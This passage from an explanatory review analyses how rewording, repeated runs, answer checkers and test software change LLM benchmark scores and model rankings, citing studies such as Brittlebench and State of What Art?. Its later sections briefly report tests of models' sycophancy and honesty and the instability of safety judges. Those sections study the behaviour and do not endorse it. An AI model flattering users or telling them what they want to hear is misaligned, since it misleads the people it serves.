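In *From Canonical to Complex*, Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning instructions more deliberately, on a much smaller benchmark of 33 undergraduate thermodynamics questions. They gave the questions to GPT-4o with 17 prompting strategies. Some prompts just asked for the answer. Others told the model not to reason, to reason in steps, to eliminate wrong options or to act as an expert, and some made emotional appeals. GPT-4o answered the whole set three times with each prompt at temperature 0.7.

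Average accuracy over three runs ranged from 36% to 54% across the 17 prompts. Single runs with the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so each three-run average had a standard error of about 3. Sampling noise alone would typically spread 17 such averages over about 10 points, compared with the 18 observed. After allowing for this noise, the true standard deviation between prompts was very roughly 4 points. This is larger than the standard error of a three-run average, so some prompts really did work better than others.

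Adding more reasoning instructions didn't reliably help. The best group of prompts included a standard chain-of-thought prompt, but also a very simple prompt and two emotional appeals. The worst group included a prompt that suppressed reasoning and one that combined chain of thought with eliminating options. Asking for an analysis first and the answer in a separate step didn't significantly improve results.

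The same study also tested degraded versions of the questions, running each version ten times. GPT-4o's accuracy was 52% on the originals and 41% when they had severe spelling and punctuation errors. Less clear wording lowered it to 40%, but some of that loss may be legitimate because the rewording could remove necessary information. For example, "which process of an ideal gas" became "which kind of gas process", but the question relies on simple properties that only an ideal gas has.

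Geißler and colleagues also compared 19 models using one basic prompt. Scores ran from 20% for an old version of GPT-3.5 to 88% for DeepSeek R1, a far wider range than the prompts produced. But at least five models scored above 80%, within 8 points of each other, and the researchers consider only a gap of 10 points or more unlikely to come from sampling alone. The test can therefore separate GPT-3.5 from the leaders but can't rank the leaders. The researchers ran all 17 prompts only on GPT-4o, so the results don't show whether another prompt would have favoured a different model.

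This interaction between model and prompt can change a ranking. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured it for tasks in which models come up with ideas. Interactions between model and prompt accounted for about 12% of the variance in originality, and repeated runs for about 11%. For the number of ideas, differences between models accounted for 51% of the variance and repeated runs for 34%. These tasks have no correct answers, so the percentages don't carry over to benchmarks. But they show that the share of variance from each source can change greatly depending on what an evaluator measures, even with the same models and prompts.

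### Brittlebench

Brittlebench tests more kinds of rewording than SCORE and includes two commercial models. Romanou and colleagues, from Meta and the Swiss university EPFL, applied 15 changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. The changes fall into four groups: word-level edits (such as typing errors), padding around the prompt, paraphrasing, and augmentation (adding a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase).

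The table gives each model's average accuracy on the original questions, without solved examples in the prompt, and how many points it lost under the worst change in each group.

| Model | Original | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
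| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results don't show how it performs when it reasons at length. The averages also cover only six benchmarks, which differ a lot. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's loss from paraphrasing is 0.7 to 12.4 points.

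Some of the losses from padding probably come from how the answers were marked. The answer checker accepted only a letter inside a special tag. When the prompts included solved examples, putting quotation marks around the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 10.7%. Guessing would have scored 20% to 25% on questions with four or five options, so the model must often have failed to give an answer that the checker could read. A different checker might have shown a much smaller effect, as Hua and colleagues found with templates.

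#### Changes in the gap between models

A loss affects a comparison only if the models lose different amounts. Under the worst word-level change, all eight models lost between 6.5 and 9.4 points, so the gaps between them changed by less than 3 points. Losses from padding ranged from 0.8 to 21.6 points, so padding should change rankings more than typing errors do, and among the six open models it did. Their average rank correlation with the original order was 0.82 after typing errors, 0.67 after padding with quotation marks, and 0.63 after padding with line breaks.

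Overall, a single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, though even a swap between two neighbours counted. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B started only 1.7 points apart, and the three Qwen models about 3 points apart. With one run per condition, some neighbours may have swapped places by chance.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4.7 points higher than GPT-5 with the published wording and stayed ahead under all 15 changes to the questions. Adding extra spaces shrank its lead to 2.7 points. The three kinds of paraphrase each roughly doubled the lead, to 9.3, 9.4 and 10.0 points, so the choice among them made little difference.

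The reversals were larger on questions with free-form answers. On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, Qwen3 32B scored 65.1% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8%. With padding, Qwen's score fell to 20.5% and Llama's to 49.2%. Qwen's original score is suspiciously low for grade-school arithmetic, so the way answers were marked may have affected these results too.

Combining two changes usually made the losses worse. In Romanou and colleagues' test of Qwen3 8B on MMLU, some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45%. They compare this with gaps of about 2% to 10% between models' original scores. But the 45% figure comes from the most harmful pairs on one small model, chosen as a case study. Comparing it with a gap between two other models also overstates the risk, because a second model might have lost accuracy under the same pair.

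#### Brittleness scores

Romanou and colleagues also calculated what they call *brittleness*, the share of the variance in right and wrong answers that occurred between versions of the same item. It was around half for most of the open models and somewhat more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. It was over half for MMLU and GPQA and lower for the other four benchmarks.

These shares don't isolate the effect of wording. Each model answered each version once, so the calculation can't separate the rendering term from the term for repeated runs. With four renderings and one run of each, the expected brittleness of the three example models is:

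| Model | Sensitive to wording? | Expected brittleness |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.75 |
| B | No | 0 |
| C | Yes | 0.83 |

A's score comes entirely from sampling noise. It is below 1 because four answers per item are too few to average out the noise, so some items look harder than others. With 15 versions, A's expected score would rise to 0.93, even though the model hadn't changed.

Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figures an upper bound on the effect of wording. They ran Claude at temperature zero and assume that its answers varied negligibly between runs. If so, brittleness counts only answers that changed with the prompt. But greedy decoding can turn a tiny difference between versions into a different answer. They would have had to sample several answers to each version to tell A from C.

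#### The effect of chain of thought

If reasoning made models less sensitive to wording, the gaps between models would be easier to measure. Romanou and colleagues tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a chain of thought on questions with typing errors, deleted words or extra spaces. The chain of thought raised accuracy overall. Of 83,870 questions, Claude answered 3,413 correctly only with a chain of thought and 1,454 only without one.

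Using a chain of thought did much less for robustness. Without one, the changes lowered Claude's accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a loss of 2.79 points. With one, they lowered it from 93.02% to 90.64%, a loss of 2.38 points. The 0.41-point improvement is statistically significant but small, and it almost disappears when measured by errors, which the changes increased by 35% without a chain of thought and by 34% with one.

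The comparison may understate the effect of reasoning. The study's standard prompt already allowed models to reason before answering, so if Claude used that prompt in both conditions, it may have reasoned in both. In the test by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, a chain of thought made GPT-4.1 much more stable. But they added irrelevant text without changing the questions, so GPT-4.1 could read each question normally once it had ignored the added text.

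Romanou and colleagues propose that reasoning helps only if changes to a question don't damage the reasoning. GPT-5 rated Claude's chains of thought from 0 to 100, and its ratings were about two points lower on the changed questions. Correct answers also tended to have higher-rated reasoning. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because the prompt gave GPT-5 the correct answer, and it may have rated reasoning more highly for leading to that answer.

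### Test settings

Two evaluators can also get different scores because they use different software. Epoch AI says that choices at every stage of testing make scores hard to compare. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch compared popular testing libraries and found that one model's score on GPQA Diamond varied from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. The libraries word their prompts differently and use default temperatures from 0 to 1.

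GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so part of this difference could be noise. By the same calculation as for AIME, a model that scores about 77% would have a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs. Four single runs with identical settings would typically span about 4 points, though averaging several runs would reduce that.

Other settings can matter far more than the prompt. The Decoder reports that on SWE-bench Verified, changing the software that gives an agent its tools moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond on some companies' servers and below 40% on others, partly because some servers cut answers short.

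But these differences don't make all published scores unreliable. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores were close to its test results.

### When each source exceeds the gap between models

Messing (2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*) explains that a large benchmark can still give a misleading comparison because the usual error bars for judging models ignore the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. As the number of questions grows, the error bars shrink but the error from these sources doesn't. With data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew. Intervals that included the missing sources still contained it 95% of the time. When Messing used estimates of the error from each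 source to decide which tests to run, the error in MMLU scores fell by about half for the same budget.

Across Brittlebench's 15 changes, Claude's lead over GPT-5 had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If other pairs of models behave similarly, a single arbitrary wording style can move a gap by about 4 points either way, however many questions there are. Wording would then matter more than sampling above roughly 330 questions for models that score 80%, because by Wang's rule the combined noise from questions and single runs has a standard deviation below 2.2 points.

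On AIME, repeated runs should come first. A single run can't establish a lead of less than about 14 points between two models that score 80%, and rewording the problems would make little difference. On MMLU-Pro, one run is precise enough to detect a one-point lead, but a lead of three or four points could depend on the prompt, and running the same prompt 20 more times wouldn't reveal this. Averaging over ten independent wording styles would cut the 4-point variation from wording to a little over 1 point.

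These figures are only a guide, because they come from one pair of models, with GPT-5 hardly reasoning, and from changes that include heavy typing errors. Among clean paraphrases alone, the lead varied by less than a point. Reasoning instructions can have a much larger effect, as Mistral Large's 18.6-point range shows, so even a ten-point lead can reverse if one model reasons and the other doesn't.

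## When rewording changes the conclusions of an evaluation

People use benchmark scores to judge how capable a model is, which of two models is better, and whether a model is above some threshold. Rewording the questions can change one of these conclusions without changing the others.

Suppose model X scores 84% and model Y scores 78% with the published wording, and a buyer requires at least 80%.

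| | Published wording | Both lose 6 points | X loses 9 points and Y loses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Y | 78% | 72% | 76% |

When both models lose six points, each looks less capable and X no longer meets the buyer's requirement, but X is still six points ahead. The order changes only when the losses are unequal. If X leads by g points, and the models lose $L_X$ and $L_Y$ points, Y overtakes X only if

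$$L_X - L_Y > g$$

Rewording can reverse the order of two models only if their scores are close or they react differently to the new wording. In Brittlebench, Claude's lead over GPT-5 varied with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If another lead varied as much and followed a normal distribution, an arbitrary change in wording would reverse a one-point lead about 32% of the time, a two-point lead 18% and a five-point lead 1%.

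### Do rankings survive rewording?

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found that an evaluation's conclusions often change when its instructions are reworded. The study changed the instruction that accompanies every question in a task and left the questions alone. GPT-3.5 wrote the new instructions and people removed the faulty ones, which left an average of 240 per task for 10 simple language tasks from the LMENTRY benchmark and 175 per task for 15 harder tasks from BIG-bench Hard. The study tested 16 open models on the LMENTRY tasks and the 11 largest on the BIG-bench Hard tasks, with 100 questions per instruction.

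The researchers measured agreement between the resulting rankings with Kendall's W. With this many instructions, W is close to the average rank correlation between pairs of rankings. W averaged 0.47 over the LMENTRY tasks and 0.78 over the BIG-bench Hard tasks.

In one extreme case, the instruction asked for a word that "excludes" a given letter, and replacing "excludes" with "lacks" reversed the ranking of two related models. Flan-T5-large's score fell from 54% to 12%, while Flan-T5-XL's rose from 19% to 81%. Mizrahi and colleagues chose this example because the change was so large, and the models are old and small.

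Lunardi and colleagues, in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found much steadier rankings. They tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. To imitate the variety of real users, they created 1,000 versions of each benchmark, randomly choosing the original wording or one of five paraphrases for each question. On MMLU, 28 models did better on the original than on these mixed versions, five did about the same and one did worse. Average accuracy over all models and benchmarks was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on paraphrases, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same questions.

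They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

τ ranges from −1 to 1, like Spearman's correlation. On all six benchmarks, τ was above 0.9 between the ranking on the original questions and the ranking by median accuracy on the mixed versions.

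Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) found a mixture of these results in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They tested 23 models on MMLU, on SQuAD (where a model has to find the answer in a Wikipedia passage) and on AMEGA (where it gives free-form answers about clinical cases). For one reworded version of each benchmark, a language model replaced words with synonyms. For the other, a program identified the grammatical changes each sentence allowed, such as active to passive, and the language model made one of them. All the tested models ran at temperature zero.

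| Benchmark | Questions | Average loss from synonyms | Average loss from syntax | τ after synonyms | τ after syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,858 | 7.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 1,000 | 3.4 points | 2.7 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 135 | 1.3 out of 50 | 0.5 out of 50 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the MMLU scores of 22 of the 23 models. Changing the syntax had less consistent effects, and five models scored slightly higher on AMEGA afterward. Kostić and colleagues conclude that model rankings are stable on MMLU but change easily on complex tasks.

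"Brittle" is a strong word for these correlations. The 23 models form 253 pairs, and a τ of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs changed order. On MMLU, about one to three did. Researchers also differ in what they count as a changed ranking. Brittlebench's figure of 63% includes any swap, and by that standard Kostić's MMLU rankings changed too.

Mizrahi and colleagues also used a severe standard, but a different one: they judged each task by its worst pair of instructions. They report that 15 of 25 tasks had at least one pair with a negative τ, meaning that most pairs of models changed order between the two instructions. But 175 instructions make more than 15,000 pairs, and this result doesn't describe the others.

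### Why the studies disagree

Whether rewording changes a ranking depends partly on how far apart the models' scores were. In Kostić's study, the best 19 models spanned 28 points on MMLU, but only 5.3 points on SQuAD when answers were scored by how close their meaning was to the reference. GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th place to 12th on SQuAD after the synonym changes, but the models in those five places had originally scored within 0.4 points of each other, so almost any change could have reordered them.

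The models Lunardi tested had average accuracies from 24% to 87%. Six of them had almost identical scores on every benchmark, near the level of guessing, as if they always picked the same option. If the correlations include those six, 168 of the 561 pairs match one of them with a better model, and rewording could hardly reverse the order of those pairs. The top five models were only four points apart, and a τ of 0.9 allows about 28 pairs to change order, so the result doesn't show that the leader would stay in first place.

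The kind of rewording also matters, because a new instruction can shift a model's whole score, while Lunardi's paraphrases differed from question to question, so their effects could partly cancel out. Lunardi's comparison also used the median of 1,000 mixed versions, which reduced the variation further. This is a good way to estimate how models would rank for a varied group of users, but it is little help in predicting how they'd rank under one particular style of wording.

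Kostić's synonym changes followed a consistent style, yet they barely affected the MMLU ranking because the models lost similar amounts. The eleven models that had scored above 75% lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points. One reason may be that the new questions were worse. In the paper's example, the correct option for a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The original phrases are names of theories, and the rewriting prompt included an instruction to keep specialist terms. Changing these names makes the question harder for every model that could answer the original, which lowers all the scores without changing their order.

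This also weakens the paper's claim that models are more sensitive to vocabulary than to grammar, because the MMLU example of a grammatical change left the answer options intact. On SQuAD, where the synonym prompt protected the answer text, the average losses were much closer (3.4 and 2.7 points).

Even within one benchmark, the mix of rewordings can determine how models rank. Thomas and Thomas ranked nine models separately on each of FormInv's eight families of rewording. On the 103 theorems, τ between the rankings for two families ranged from 0.00 to 0.91, though the most extreme reversals involve the two smallest families. No model was best on all eight, so the number of rewordings included from each family influences which model ranks first overall.

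It is harder to say whether complex tasks make rankings less stable, as Kostić and colleagues believe. Finding an answer in a passage isn't obviously more complex than answering MMLU's questions on law or physics. The less stable benchmarks also had far fewer questions, and the models' scores on them were closer together, which could also explain the instability. The researchers could separate these explanations by drawing random sets of 135 MMLU questions and checking whether the rankings became just as unstable.

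Scores on open-ended tasks also vary from one response to the next. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of models' ideas, compared six wordings of its request. One model averaged 5.16 with the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the others. For most pairs of wordings, the model rankings were still more similar than expected by chance. Each model gave only ten responses per wording, so some of the remaining disagreement may be sampling noise.

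The way answers were marked probably explains some of the instability that Mizrahi and colleagues found. They required an exact match on the BIG-bench tasks, but they also put an example of the answer format into every BIG-bench Hard instruction. They don't describe doing this for LMENTRY, where rankings agreed much less, though the tasks and the set of models also differed. On LMENTRY, adding "Q:" to an instruction lowered MPT-7B's accuracy by an average of 56 points. Adding "Q:" is unlikely to stop a model from finding a rhyme, so the checker may have rejected correct answers. Rankings also became steadier in Hua and colleagues' study when a judging model replaced rule-based marking.

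Using a model to judge answers can bring the instability back. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a test in which a judge marked four models' answers under five wordings of its instructions. When the judge marked whether answers to factual questions were correct, τ between the rankings from different wordings averaged just 0.18. The four models may have been too close to rank from 100 answers each.

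All these comparisons gave every model the same wording. Developers who choose their own prompts can create differences that a shared prompt would not. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows this with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. When the researchers gave one model its best prompt and all the others their worst, any model could take first place, including one that had been last. In a more realistic case, where the other models used their default prompts, one model rose from fifth place to third.

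### Scores near a threshold

Rewording can change a conclusion that depends on a fixed threshold even when the ranking of the models is stable. In Kostić's study, the order of the models hardly changed, but suppose a buyer had required at least 80% on MMLU. Eight models would have passed with the published wording, three after the grammatical changes and none after the synonym changes.

The buyer would have been wrong to reject all eight models because of the synonyms, since some of the synonyms were bad. The grammatical changes are less open to that objection, and they still made five models fall below the threshold. Four of the five had originally scored within a point of it. The fifth, GPT-OSS 20B, fell from 81.4% to 79.1%.

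Safety tests often report a rate of harmful responses, and a developer may want to show that the rate is below some limit. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording the judging model's instructions without changing their meaning can move this rate by more than 20 percentage points. Wording mattered more than the design of the instructions. Asking the judge to assess a response in separate parts instead of as a whole changed the average rate only from 13.6% to 10.7%. Verdicts about copyright were especially sensitive to rewording. If a judge finds that 10% of a model's responses are harmful, the developer therefore can't claim to be under a 15% limit without trying other wordings of the judge's instructions.

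### Tests of behaviour

Safety researchers also test what models tend to do, such as whether they lie or flatter users. Rewording could affect these tests at least as much as tests of ability, but there is less evidence about it.

In a five-day project in mid-2026, a small team tested 14 models on honesty, willingness to persuade users of questionable claims, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini produced 26 variations of each prompt, which the team arranged in tiers, from formatting and typing errors up to tone, sentiment and framing. The team expected higher tiers to have larger effects and more capable models to be more consistent across variations.

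The results supported neither expectation. The same variation often raised a model's score on one test and lowered it on another, or affected two models in opposite ways. On the sycophancy test, the variations changed almost every model's score more than repeating the original prompt did, but this was less clear on the other two tests.

Phrasing a request as a hypothetical consistently made models more sycophantic. The effect was larger for less capable models, though a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. This is one result among 78 combinations of variation and test, about four of which would look significant by chance.

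The experiment was too small to support many further conclusions. It used only seven base prompts (two for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy) and ran each variation four times. On the honesty and persuasion tests, a model's result for one variation is therefore based on eight yes-or-no verdicts, which gives a standard error of up to 18 points. Many models also scored close to the minimum or maximum on the original prompts, so their scores could move far in only one direction.

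#### When behaviour should change

If rewording the bus problem changes a model's answer, at least one of its answers is wrong. A test of behaviour often has no answer key, and a model can be right to behave differently when the framing changes.

Rewording a prompt can change what counts as a good reply. If one user writes, "I've just lost my job. What did I do wrong?" and a manager writes, "List this employee's mistakes," the facts may be the same, but the first user should probably get a gentler reply. A model that praises a novel after a user says "imagine that you loved my book" may be playing along, not flattering the user. If a judge counted all such praise as sycophancy, the measured rate would rise under hypothetical framing even if nobody had been misled.

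However, tone should not change everything. The employee's mistakes are the same in both cases, and a model that leaves out the serious ones to be kind has given a worse answer. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) reports that GPT-4 adapted to the user's tone on everyday questions and sometimes softened bad news, but stayed neutral on sensitive topics such as drugs, whatever the tone. Whether this softening is good or bad depends on whether the replies still contained the bad news.

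Even logically equivalent wordings can suggest different things, so a change in answer isn't always a mistake. "Nine in ten patients survive" and "one in ten patients dies" report the same fact, but a doctor who chooses the first may be hinting that the operation is worth having, and a patient can reasonably take the hint. Still, some shifts are too large to excuse this way. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models chose option B in 4.3% of 1,640 responses to one version of a scenario and in 68.8% of 1,640 responses to a logically equivalent version. If each option had the same consequences in both versions, a model that decides by consequences should not have changed its answer so often. The study used one fixed wording of each version, so it can't show whether the framing or some incidental choice of words caused the shift.

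An evaluator can separate these possibilities by deciding in advance which changes should not affect a model's behaviour, such as extra spaces, typing errors and most synonyms. If those changes shift the model's honesty score by ten points, a ten-point effect of framing is not evidence that framing matters. If they barely shift it, the effect of framing is probably real, and the evaluator can ask whether the behaviour was appropriate.

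### Which claims need which score

A single wording can be enough to compare two models whose scores are far apart. Among the 20 models in Kostić's study that scored above 55% on MMLU, the smallest loss from synonyms was 5.7 points and the largest was 10.2, so the synonyms could not have reversed a lead of more than 4.5 points. But no margin is always safe. Flan-T5-large lost a 35-point lead over Flan-T5-XL because of one word in an instruction. A wide lead on a single wording is convincing only if the checker can parse both models' answers and the instruction lets both models reason to the same extent.

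When one model leads another narrowly, the evaluator should test both on the same set of wordings and average the difference between their scores. The average is also the right score for a claim about how well a model serves ordinary users, if the wordings resemble what users write. Some bad paraphrases can be included without much effect on rankings by average score. Between 10% and 16% of the instructions that GPT-3.5 wrote for Mizrahi and colleagues were faulty, but removing them hardly changed the rankings by average or maximum score.

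Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum score for a developer who will put every request into one fixed template, because the developer can look for one that suits the model. The maximum can be far above the average. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best instruction and averaged 17%. The developer should confirm the best template's score on new questions, since the highest of many scores is partly luck.

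They also propose a combined score for products in which users write their own prompts:

$$\text{combined} = \text{max} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{max} - \text{average})\bigr)$$

Falcon-7B would score 0.74 × 0.43, or about 32%. This figure is hard to relate to any user's experience. Users who each write their own instruction would succeed about 17% of the time if their wordings resembled the tested ones, and the average score already gives that figure.

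Claims that something will always or never happen require worst-case scoring. An example is the claim that a model refuses to help with weapons however the user asks. A claim that the model will succeed every time also requires repeated runs, as in Humanity's First Exam.

For dangerous abilities, the worst case is the model's highest score. A developer who claims that a model can't carry out a cyberattack has to look for the wording on which it performs best, because an attacker would do the same. A low average over paraphrases, or a low score on the hardest one, would be falsely reassuring. One wording is enough to show that the model does have the ability, as long as the success is repeatable and the prompt didn't give away the solution.
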